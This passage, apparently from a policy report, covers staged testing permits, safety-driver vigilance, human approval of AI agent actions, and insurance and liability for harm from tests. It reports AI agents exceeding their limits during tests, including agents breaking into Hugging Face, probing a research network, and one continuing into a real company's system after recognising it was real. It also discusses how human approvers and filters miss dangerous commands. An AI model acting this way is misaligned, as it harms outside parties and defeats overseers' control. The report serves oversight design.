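Their argument is stronger for a model that no customer has ever used than for one already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work before a product reaches the market. It also has the awkward result that a developer would have fewer duties towards outsiders while a model was untested and had reduced safeguards than after the safety work was finished and the model was on sale. If the Commission loses on this point, lawmakers could close the gap by removing the exclusion for tests that can affect people or systems outside the developer's control.

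### Proposals for prior approval in the United States

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed US legislation that would require the leading AI developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

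David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that rules serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out smaller rivals. A company worth billions of dollars can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would benefit if the law required everyone to follow its practices. But a law could be limited to developers of the most capable models, and the known break-ins came mostly from the largest companies' tests. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to let others write the details, but it does not show that prior review is a bad idea.

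Criticism also came from people who want stricter control. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The case for putting the duty into law is stronger if a company can abandon a voluntary promise when competition grows.

For bystanders, the timing of the review matters most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review shortly before a model goes on sale would have come too late. A check before training would come too early to show what the finished model could do. A review could have protected Hugging Face if it had taken place after training but before anyone gave the agents a hard hacking task, and if it had examined the test environment as closely as the model. Evaluators inside the company could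 do this if they had the authority to delay a test. If they could only publish their findings afterwards, bystanders would have to rely on the developer to act on them.

### Permit features that suit agents

The order of California's stages also suits AI agents. An agent can start on a copied network with no internet connection, then move to a short list of outside systems whose owners have agreed, then to the open internet with a person approving its actions, and finally to working without that approval. To move up a stage, the developer should have to show that specialists have tried to get out of the test environment and failed. Many hours without an incident are weak evidence that the environment is secure if no agent has yet looked for a gap. Each stage should end with a decision by someone who does not depend on the test going ahead.

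An agent needs different operating limits from a car. A car's permit names roads, speeds and hours, while an agent's could name the systems it may contact, the actions it may take, how many copies may run at once and the hours when staff are on duty to stop them. The developer should enforce these limits outside the agent, for example with a network filter that blocks every address not on an approved list. Telling an agent to stay within its limits is not enough, since Anthropic's model continued into a real company's system even after acknowledging that the system was real.

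The software gap in California's rules would be much more serious for agents, because replacing the model can change almost everything about how the system behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute was slow to reconsider its agents' internet access when stronger models arrived. Developers should therefore need a new review when they replace the model, reduce safeguards, add tools, greatly increase the number of copies or let the copies exchange messages. Small changes could go ahead after the developer had repeated a fixed set of containment tests, because a regulator that had to review every change would face a constant stream of applications.

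A permit for agents could also include targeted restrictions like California's. After the July outage at OpenAI, a regulator could have ordered the company to run fewer copies and disconnect them from all shared services until someone had explained their messages.

Deciding who should grant the permit is harder. A Californian official can order a car off Californian roads, but an AI agent running on a computer in the United States can reach a server in Australia. The country where the developer runs the test can best inspect and stop it, though its government may care more about its own companies than about people abroad. Other countries could reduce that problem by accepting only permits that cover harm abroad on the same terms as harm at home and give the affected government a contact who can stop the test at any hour.

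## Safety drivers and other human supervisors

A regulator can require a developer to keep a person in the car, but the rule protects bystanders only if that person can catch the system's mistakes. A safety driver has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the car will deal with it, and brake or steer, all within a few seconds. Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake so they could take over quickly.

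Safety drivers find it difficult to judge when to take over because the car usually does brake. If they take over whenever somebody steps off the kerb, they never find out what the system would have done, which defeats the purpose of the test, but waiting to see uses up the time they need to stop the car.

### Experiments on watching a machine

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, which they found demanding and stressful. They detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). People also become more complacent about an automated system as it becomes more reliable,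 according to research that the NTSB cites, so a safety driver may be least alert when the car is nearly ready for sale.

One critic, Hancock, argues that the decline comes from the artificial tasks that experimenters impose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, replies that similar lapses occur in automated driving and military surveillance. There is also some evidence from real roads. In a four-week trial that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, drivers paid less attention to the road when the car was steering than when they drove themselves. However, they were ordinary motorists, not people employed to watch the road.

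Even people who are looking at a hazard may fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on a Swedish test track. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself behind another car, at up to 43 mph, while a hidden experimenter drove from the back seat. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and that they had to supervise it. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The Volvo did not brake or sound a warning. Of the 76 people who faced this, 21 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

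*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same drives in more detail. The object came into full view about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. Thirty of the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not make them respond earlier. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the instructions had given objects in the lane as an example of something it could not handle. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but drivers rated their trust after the event, which may have affected their answers. An earlier analysis also found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

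Trained safety drivers might do better than these participants, who had no such training. But the participants had only half an hour of smooth driving to start trusting the car, while Uber's safety driver in Tempe had completed the same loop 73 times.

A newer experiment suggests that supervision slows people down even when hazards are common. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, put 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes steering and sometimes supervising a system that they knew could not respond to hazards. A real or potential hazard appeared about once a minute. When a hazard turned into a real danger, supervisors had looked at it as early as drivers did, but they acted later:

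| Hazard | Extra delay when supervising | Extra distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.97 seconds | 43 feet |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.64 seconds | 28 feet |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.05 seconds | 46 feet |

People often slowed down before a pedestrian stepped into the road when they were driving, but tended to wait until the pedestrian had stepped out when they were supervising. A similar delay in Tempe would have used up between a quarter and two fifths of the roughly 2.6 seconds an attentive driver had to start braking.

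### Choosing and training safety drivers

In November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies, published guidance on safety drivers. SAE International then included much of it in its own recommendations, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). Developers are not required to follow either document.

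The consortium (AVSC, 2019) recommends candidates who have at least three years' driving experience, have no serious traffic offence in the past three years, and pass a drug test and a criminal record check. It also recommends that interviewers look for people who expect the system to fail, which fits the finding that only drivers who trusted the system crashed on the Swedish track.

Training begins in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors cause faults so that trainees can practise taking over. AVSC says instructors should never do this on public roads. Trainees must pass a written test and a driving test before they supervise a car in traffic. Before trips, managers should brief the crew on software changes and known weaknesses. At Uber, a useful briefing would have told the crew that the software paused emergency braking for one second and had no planned response to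 jaywalkers.

In July 2026 SAE International added certification for individuals. Under its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), approved examiners test a driver's skills, and an independent administrator keeps the records. This helps developers compare candidates, but an exam can measure how well someone takes over a car more easily than whether they will stay attentive into the fourth hour of a quiet shift.

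### Supervising the supervisor

Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 with new rules. The table compares these with its earlier practice and with the AVSC guidance.

| Practice | Uber before the crash | Uber from December 2018 | AVSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | One person | Two people | At least two in early testing |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 hours at most | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 | A written limit, with a 15-minute break every 2 hours |
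| Phones | Banned in a general policy booklet | Banned in a separate policy that each person signs | Personal devices banned for the driver, and for the second person while the system is driving |
| Attention | Video recordings, seldom reviewed | A chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor | Live warnings, or regular review of recordings |
| Raising concerns | Staff could report rule-breaking | Any employee could request a suspension of testing | Staff should record concerns and share them openly |

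Two hours between breaks is a long time, given that the simulator study found a marked decline within 40 minutes. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, and points instead to the rules for pilots, truck drivers and train crews. Drivers cannot reliably tell when they need a rest. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a gap between how drivers thought they had performed with automation and how they actually performed. Where two qualified drivers share a car, they could easily swap seats every half hour.

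Live monitoring of the driver's gaze would have caught the long glances away from the road in Tempe, one of which lasted 26.5 seconds. It helps less with a driver who watches the road but assumes that the car will brake. On the Swedish track, reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of those people still crashed. A reviewer should therefore use the recordings to check both where the driver was looking and how soon the driver prepared to brake when a pedestrian approached.

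Uber let employees ask for testing to be suspended, and it moved operational safety and training into a department separate from the engineers developing the system. The separation matters because a manager under pressure to collect test data may refuse a request to stop. A stronger rule would let a safety driver end a trip without asking anyone and require an independent manager to approve resuming it.

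The lower speed probably gave supervisors the most extra time. Uber had tested at up to 45 mph, but it restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. With the braking that police measured in Tempe, a car stops from 25 mph in about 23 feet. If a driver first sees a pedestrian 243 feet ahead, as in Tempe, that leaves about 6 seconds to react instead of 2.6. The NTSB said only that the new staffing and monitoring began to address the failures in oversight.

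### Whether two people see more than one

If two observers each miss one hazard in ten and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same hazard one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If their lapses always coincide, perhaps because both look down at the same tablet, together they will miss one hazard in ten, as many as one observer would alone.

The benefit of a second supervisor can also be lost because two people who know about each other may each make less effort, as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people a simulated control room in a chemical plant, where one of three tasks was to check an automated process 144 times in about 48 minutes. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, while those who thought a partner was checking the same process made 85. Together, each pair covered 125, which was not significantly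 more than one person working alone.

In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task and expected only a team score found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. In the example above, the same reduction would lower each observer's detection rate from 90 per cent to 67.5 per cent. Even if their lapses were independent, the pair would then miss 0.325 × 0.325, or about 10.6 per cent of hazards, slightly more than the 10 per cent one careful person would miss. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked as hard as people on their own, and the pair did better than one person.

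A developer that puts two people in a car should therefore assess them separately. It should also give them different jobs, so that the second person can watch the road whenever there is nothing to record. Unlike the pairs in the laboratory, who sat behind partitions, two people in a car can each see whether the other has taken out a phone.

### Passenger seats and remote control rooms

The second person usually cannot brake. They have to warn the driver, who then has to understand and respond, and this uses up part of the few seconds available. Some robotaxi tests have relied only on a person in the passenger seat. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, its employee usually sat there, out of reach of the pedals. Videos from the first weeks showed employees stopping the car with a button on the central screen. The button is adequate when a car blocks a junction or heads slowly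 towards a parked van, but it is a poor substitute for a brake pedal when a child runs out, because the employee has to find it and cannot steer around the child at the same time.

Remote staff have even less chance of preventing a sudden collision. Waymo has said that its remote workers respond to the car's requests for information, such as which way to go around an obstruction, while its software continues to drive. Even a worker who could brake remotely would see the street after a delay. If the video and the command took a total of 0.3 seconds to travel, a car at 40 mph would cover about 18 feet in that time, plus the distance it covered while the worker reacted. A worker responsible for several cars may also be looking at another one.

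Remote staff can still help bystanders by calling an ambulance, keeping a damaged car from moving off with someone underneath it, or taking a whole fleet off the road when one car shows a dangerous fault. But moving safety drivers to a control room removes the emergency backup, so a developer should first have to show that the car can handle emergencies alone. SAE International's guidance on test drivers doesn't address this move because it covers only people inside the vehicle.

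### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, she argues, absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

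One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

The Tempe crash fits this argument, since Uber designed the safety driver's job but only the driver faced criminal charges. The day after the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, its chairman told a Senate committee that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation" (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). Visual Expert calls it a nearly universal finding that supervisors react more slowly the longer the automation has been driving.

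The reply is that Uber's safety driver had a duty and the means to carry it out. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to save the aircraft while relying on misleading instruments, whereas she had a clear view and a working brake pedal, and a rule barred her from using a phone. Somebody who accepts a job protecting strangers owes them a reasonable effort, even if the job is dull. Automation complacency explains a wandering mind much better than it explains streaming a television show for the whole trip.

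Both arguments can be right, because the driver and the company can both be to blame. Elish's argument is strongest as a warning that a developer who treats the crash as one employee's misconduct can replace the employee and leave the job unchanged. To be fair, investigators should ask first whether a conscientious person could have done that job for a whole shift, and then whether this driver made a conscientious effort.

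### People who approve an AI agent's actions

A developer can make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before a risky action, but a car in moving traffic cannot wait. The agent's supervisor therefore does not need fast reactions. The main danger is that the supervisor will approve actions without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users leave them unread. But users reject 39 per cent of the agent's longer plans, so they do object when they stop to consider a proposal. The same source reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off all permission checks or told the program not to ask again about system commands.

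Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline resembles the one in the driving simulator, but it followed the number of decisions as well as the time spent.

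An automatic filter, which Anthropic sells as part of the product, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the filter missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is less than one percentage point more than the filter alone.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was replacing human approval with the filter as the default setting. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and might have read more carefully at their own companies. But even if careful users caught three times as many commands, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once with the filter, but returns to manual approval for work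 that affects other teams.

An AI agent can take too many actions for a person to approve each one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in five days. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would have taken one person almost 147 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour shifts. Many of the actions would also have looked harmless in isolation. For example, whether a login is an intrusion depends on who owns the account, and a supervisor may not be able to tell that from the command alone.

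A person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could easily become a crumple zone in Elish's sense. The log would record that a human had authorised the harmful action, even if the developer had designed a task that nobody could do well. Developers should therefore reserve human approval for the few actions that could seriously affect outsiders, such as using credentials, publishing code or contacting a stranger. Each request should state in plain language whom the action would affect and whether anyone could undo it. Automatic filters and fixed access limits can handle the other actions.

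Several safety-driver practices would improve the approvals that remain:

- **Selection and training.** The approver has to understand the commands and know which systems belong to outsiders.
- **Breaks.** A limit on the number of decisions per session makes more sense than a limit on hours alone. On Anthropic's figures, 50 requests is already too many.
- **Practice faults.** The developer can insert fake dangerous requests during real work, because refusing or approving a fake request has no effect outside the screen. Car developers can do this only on a closed course.
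- **A second person.** For the most serious actions, two people can decide separately, without seeing each other's answer, and receive individual feedback.
- **Review of recordings.** Approval times are easy to log. Someone who approves a page of code in two seconds has not read it.

Watching the approver's eyes would help less, since a person can look at a command without understanding it.

Approvers also need the authority to stop every copy of an agent before anyone has proved that something is wrong. When OpenAI's agents probed its research network in June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. The safer rule would have been to pause it until someone could explain the activity. A safety driver who brakes hard for a false alarm on a busy road can cause a collision, but pausing an agent for an afternoon usually only delays the developer's work.

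## Insurance and compensation for those harmed

When supervision fails and a test injures someone, that person may need money within weeks to cover treatment and lost wages. To get it, they have to find out who ran the test, show that somebody is legally responsible, prove what the injury cost and collect from a developer or insurer that can pay. Elaine Herzberg's family reached an agreement with Uber in 11 days, but a victim whose case attracts less attention may have to go through every step.

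### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a test car knocks down a cyclist, who cannot work for a year. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist must prove that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused the injury. This is fairly easy if the safety driver was looking at a phone, because the cyclist doesn't need to know anything about the software, and employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work.

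Proof is harder if the safety driver was attentive or the car was empty. The cyclist then has to show that the developer was careless in designing the system or in judging it ready for the road. The evidence is in the developer's sensor logs, fault lists and earlier test results. A claimant in a US court can demand these records only after filing a suit, and usually needs an expert who knows what to ask for. If the developer objects that the records contain trade secrets, the judge may let the cyclist's lawyers read them but not share them, so the next victim has to go through the same process. The details of Uber's one-second braking pause became public only because the NTSB investigated, which took 20 months.

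In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the product was defective, rather than that its maker was careless. In the United States, bystanders can bring these claims as well as buyers. But to prove that a design was defective, many courts require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative that would have been safer, which again requires experts and internal records. The rules apply to companies that sell or distribute products, and a developer has done neither with a prototype that its own staff drive. A pedestrian may therefore have a clearer product claim if hit by a customer's car running "beta" software than if hit by a less finished test car.

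A revised EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so it could dispute liability for a prototype.

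Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm must pay for it even if they were careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but traditionally not to driving. A victim could argue that testing an unfinished driving system is different from ordinary driving, but a judge might not agree. Germany makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable for injuries it causes, except in cases of force majeure. The limit on this liability is €10 million for accidents caused by automated driving functions, twice the usual amount.

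Strict liability removes the need to examine the software for mistakes. An injured cyclist still has to prove that the car caused the injury and how much the injury cost, and a court can usually reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame.

### How much cover a tester must carry

Someone who wins a claim will recover little if the developer has run out of money. The California DMV's 2026 rules keep the requirement that a developer show, before testing, that it could pay $5 million in judgments for death, injury or property damage. It can do so with insurance, a bond or a certificate of self-insurance. A certificate protects victims least, since it depends on the developer staying solvent. The required amount is also the same for a developer with 200 cars as for one with two.

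Great Britain requires all motorists to have insurance that covers death or injury without an upper limit and at least £1.2 million of property damage. For tests without a safety driver, the Department for Transport also asks for enough insurance to cover all liabilities from the vehicle and its operations (*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026).

At the other extreme, the Arizona governor's 2018 order required developers of driverless cars to follow the ordinary insurance rules. The minimum for a private car was then $15,000 for one person's death or injury and $30,000 in total for everyone hurt in an accident. The state has since raised the limits to $25,000 and $50,000. A large company would normally carry far more, but a small one could have met the earlier minimum with a policy that might not pay for a week in intensive care.

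One way to judge California's figure is to compare it with the value of a statistical life, which officials use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation puts this value at $14.2 million for 2025. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

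California's $5 million is about 35 per cent of that. When the state legislature chose the figure in 2012, the official value was $9.1 million, so the figure was about 55 per cent of it. The same proportion today would be $7.8 million. Courts don't use the official value to set damages, and many families of people killed in crashes receive much less. But serious injuries can cost more than deaths, because the victim may need decades of care. The robotaxi developer Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco in 2023.

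Insurance cover runs out faster when a car hits several people. Suppose a test car runs into a queue at a bus stop and a court awards the four victims $6 million, $4 million, $1.5 million and $500,000, a total of $12 million. The $5 million minimum for cover does not limit what the developer owes, so a rich developer would pay the rest. If the developer were bankrupt and the victims shared the $5 million in proportion to their awards, each would get about 42 per cent of their award, and the most badly injured person would receive $2.5 million instead of $6 million.

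### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Ordinary motor insurance covers damage for which the driver is at fault. As the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, an accident involving an automated car is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle. Without a special rule, the victim could wait years for compensation while the owner, the manufacturer and the software company blame one another.

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* takes the victim out of that dispute:

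1. An automated vehicle causes an accident, wholly or partly, while driving itself.
2. The vehicle's insurer pays for the death, injury or property damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If it recovers more than it paid, it must give the difference to the victim.

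The insurer has the lawyers and engineers to argue over sensor logs, and enough repeat business to make doing so worthwhile. It cannot use a policy exclusion to avoid paying a bystander. Even if the car's owner tampered with the software, the insurer must pay the bystander first and can then recover the money from the owner. Certain public bodies must themselves pay for harm caused by their uninsured vehicles.

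A victim's own carelessness can still reduce their compensation. The Act treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, so a court can divide the blame as it would between two people. A pedestrian who loses £1 million and is 25 per cent responsible would receive £750,000.

The main provision, in the part headed *Automated vehicles*, has been in force since April 2021, but it has a large gap for public tests. It covers only vehicles the government has listed as capable of safely driving themselves, and a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. The Department for Transport requires listing for driverless pilots but treats trials with a safety driver separately. A person in Herzberg's position would therefore have to rely on ordinary motor insurance and prove that someone was at fault, which is weaker protection than the provision gives people harmed by a finished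 system. Extending the provision to every car under test would close the gap and spare victims from having to show whether the human or the software was driving.

### Injuries in medical research

Medical researchers also test unfinished products on people, and some countries guarantee compensation for participants who are injured. The United States does not guarantee it. If a study involves more than minimal risk, federal rules require researchers to tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but do not require them to provide either. An injured participant may have to sue for negligence.

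Germany requires insurance for clinical drug trials. The policy must provide at least €500,000 for each participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work, and it must pay even if nobody else is liable. EU law requires every member state to have some system for compensating people injured in drug trials.

The usual justification for these schemes is that participants accept a risk for the benefit of others, so society or the sponsor should compensate them if they are harmed. That reason applies at least as strongly to a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. But these schemes, like most research rules, normally exclude bystanders, such as someone a participant infects. A rule for public tests should therefore require payment, without proof of fault, to everyone the test harms. Causation would often be simpler to establish than in medicine, where doctors may struggle to tell a drug's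 side effects from the illness it was meant to treat.

### Rocket launches and maximum probable loss

A US launch company must insure against claims from the public before it receives a licence. The FAA sets the amount separately for each launch or series of launches by calculating the "maximum probable loss". For third parties, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. If a launch had a 1 in 5 million chance of causing $80 million of damage and a 1 in 50 million chance of causing $300 million, the company would need to insure for $80 million.

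The law caps the required insurance at $500 million. Above the insured amount, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, a figure that rises with inflation from 1989. Congress has to approve the money, however, and the government will not pay for a company's wilful misconduct. The scheme also has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly moved. The company is again responsible for any loss beyond both layers, and the victims bear whatever it cannot pay.

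This method matches the insurance to the test, so a small rocket over the ocean needs less cover than a large one near a city. It also limits the premium, because the company does not have to insure against every conceivable disaster. But the amount required depends on how the regulator values a casualty. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2012 that the FAA was still using $3 million per casualty, a figure from 1988.

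The scheme provides money, but an American victim must still prove a claim under ordinary law. A victim abroad has a stronger position because the 1972 Liability Convention requires the state that launches an object to compensate people in other countries for damage on the ground, regardless of fault, though the victim's government has to bring the claim.

| Arrangement | What the victim must show | Who pays first | What a bystander may lack |
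|---|---|---|---|
| California's minimum cover | Negligence or a defect | The developer, its insurer or the company behind its bond | Full payment, if several people are hurt and the developer fails |
| British insurer-pays-first rule | That a listed car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer | Protection in tests with a safety driver |
| German drug-trial insurance | That the trial caused the injury | The insurer | Any right to payment, because it covers participants |
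| US launch licence | Liability under ordinary law | The company's insurer | Certainty above the insured amount |

### Claims against the developer of an AI agent

Most known losses from agent tests have been financial. Suppose an agent under test uses a leaked password to enter a clinic's booking system, copies 3,000 patient records and scrambles the appointments. The clinic spends $20,000 on investigators and loses $15,000 of business while the system is down. Each patient spends an hour or two, worth perhaps $50, changing passwords and watching for fraud. The total loss is $185,000, and the patients bear more than four fifths of it. None would hire a lawyer over $50, but they could combine their losses in a group claim if somebody told them what had happened and whose agent had done it.

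The clinic has a claim worth pursuing, but the law is poorly suited to it. In many US states, people cannot normally recover purely financial losses under negligence law if there was no injury or physical damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law, allows a civil suit when losses, including the cost of investigation and repair, reach $5,000 within a year. But the clinic would have as much trouble as a prosecutor in showing that the developer intended the access. The revised EU directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only for individuals who did not use the data for professional purposes, so it would not help the clinic.

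Victims may do better by claiming on their own insurance. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), ordinary cyber policies can cover forensic investigations, system recovery, legal costs and lost business, which is commonly the largest part of a claim. Such a policy would probably cover a break-in by somebody else's agent, since it looks much like any other hack. Coverage is less certain when a company's own agent does damage with access the company gave it, because most policies are written for a specific security event and there may be no attacker or unauthorised login.

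Insurance helps only those who have a policy. A volunteer-run wiki is unlikely to have one, and an insured clinic still has to pay for losses up to its deductible. Claims Journal writes that the incidents at the AI companies caused no reported damage, but that leaves out work such as Hugging Face rebuilding its machines. Much of this cost never appears in insurance figures because the victims' own staff do the work.

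### What insurers excluded and offered in 2026

A developer's liability insurance might also pay people who are harmed. Older policies seldom mention AI, so they may or may not cover it. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now replacing it with explicit coverage or, more often, with exclusions.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The widest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general business liability policy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This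 definition clearly includes an agent built on a language model. It fits a driving system less well because steering is not obviously "content", though an insurer might argue that steering is a response.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it removes cover for the use or development of AI from policies for professional mistakes and company directors' liability. A developer whose policy contained this exclusion would have no cover under it if the developer's agent harmed a stranger.

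US regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Approval allows an insurer to use a form but does not mean that it has. A co-author of the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who expects rapid adoption acknowledged that some insurers may prefer to charge more and keep the business.

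Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE, for example, told Reuters that it treats AI as amplifying familiar cyber risks. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations at once.

Companies including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL also sell policies written specifically for AI. These cover risks such as false outputs, copyright claims and models that perform worse than promised. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers are covering some types of AI risk and rejecting others. They worked from public descriptions and treat their total for explicit cover as an upper limit. A policy that compensates a business when a model performs poorly does not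 compensate a stranger whose server that model enters.

Some insurers want to prevent losses as well as pay for them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that stands to lose its own money has good reason to look for gaps in a test environment. But no company has to buy such a policy, and those with the weakest controls may be the least willing to let an insurer inspect them.

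### Compulsory insurance and strict liability for frontier developers

The case for making insurance compulsory is clearest when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. In earlier work, Trout argued that liability for a narrow class of catastrophes should be strict, capped and confined to the developer, as it is in parts of the nuclear industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

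Other proposals focus on victims. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries their models caused to non-users. In 2022, the European Commission proposed making it easier for victims to prove fault in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on cybersecurity as well as nuclear power, and proposes requiring developers to keep monitoring their systems and repair weaknesses.

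Critics object that nobody can price the worst losses. If experts put the annual chance of a $1 billion loss anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected annual loss ranges from $100,000 to $10 million, and an insurer has little basis for choosing a premium. Many losses can also occur at once, as when identical agents fail together. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects about ten claims a year. But if all the customers depend on one model and it fails, the insurer could owe $1 billion in a day. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only new obstacle to insuring AI.

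Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Compulsory insurance therefore cannot guarantee payment after a catastrophe, but it can still work for smaller losses. The launch rules, for example, require a set amount of insurance and leave the government to decide what to do about losses above that amount.

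A second objection is that insured developers may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making the developer pay the first part of each loss, charging more for risky tests, inspecting the controls and refusing cover to careless applicants. It is uncertain whether they do this well. Trout collects examples of insurers enforcing safety codes, but also of insurers underpricing risk to win customers and accepting paperwork instead of real precautions. Insurance therefore cannot replace an independent review of the test.

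Trout expects compulsory insurance to improve safety much less for small, frequent accidents, because ordinary liability and the market already encourage care in those cases. That is a reasonable argument about prevention, but the clinic in the example needs compensation even if the insurance makes nobody more careful.

The third objection is that compulsory cover would keep small companies out. A flat requirement of $100 million would do this, because the premium would take up a large part of a startup's budget but very little of a large company's. Scaling the cover to the risk of the test reduces the problem. A startup that runs its agent on a copy of a network, with no outside connection, would need very little cover. It should need more if it gives the same agent open internet access, because a clinic harmed by the agent loses just as much when the developer is small.

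### What authorities could require now

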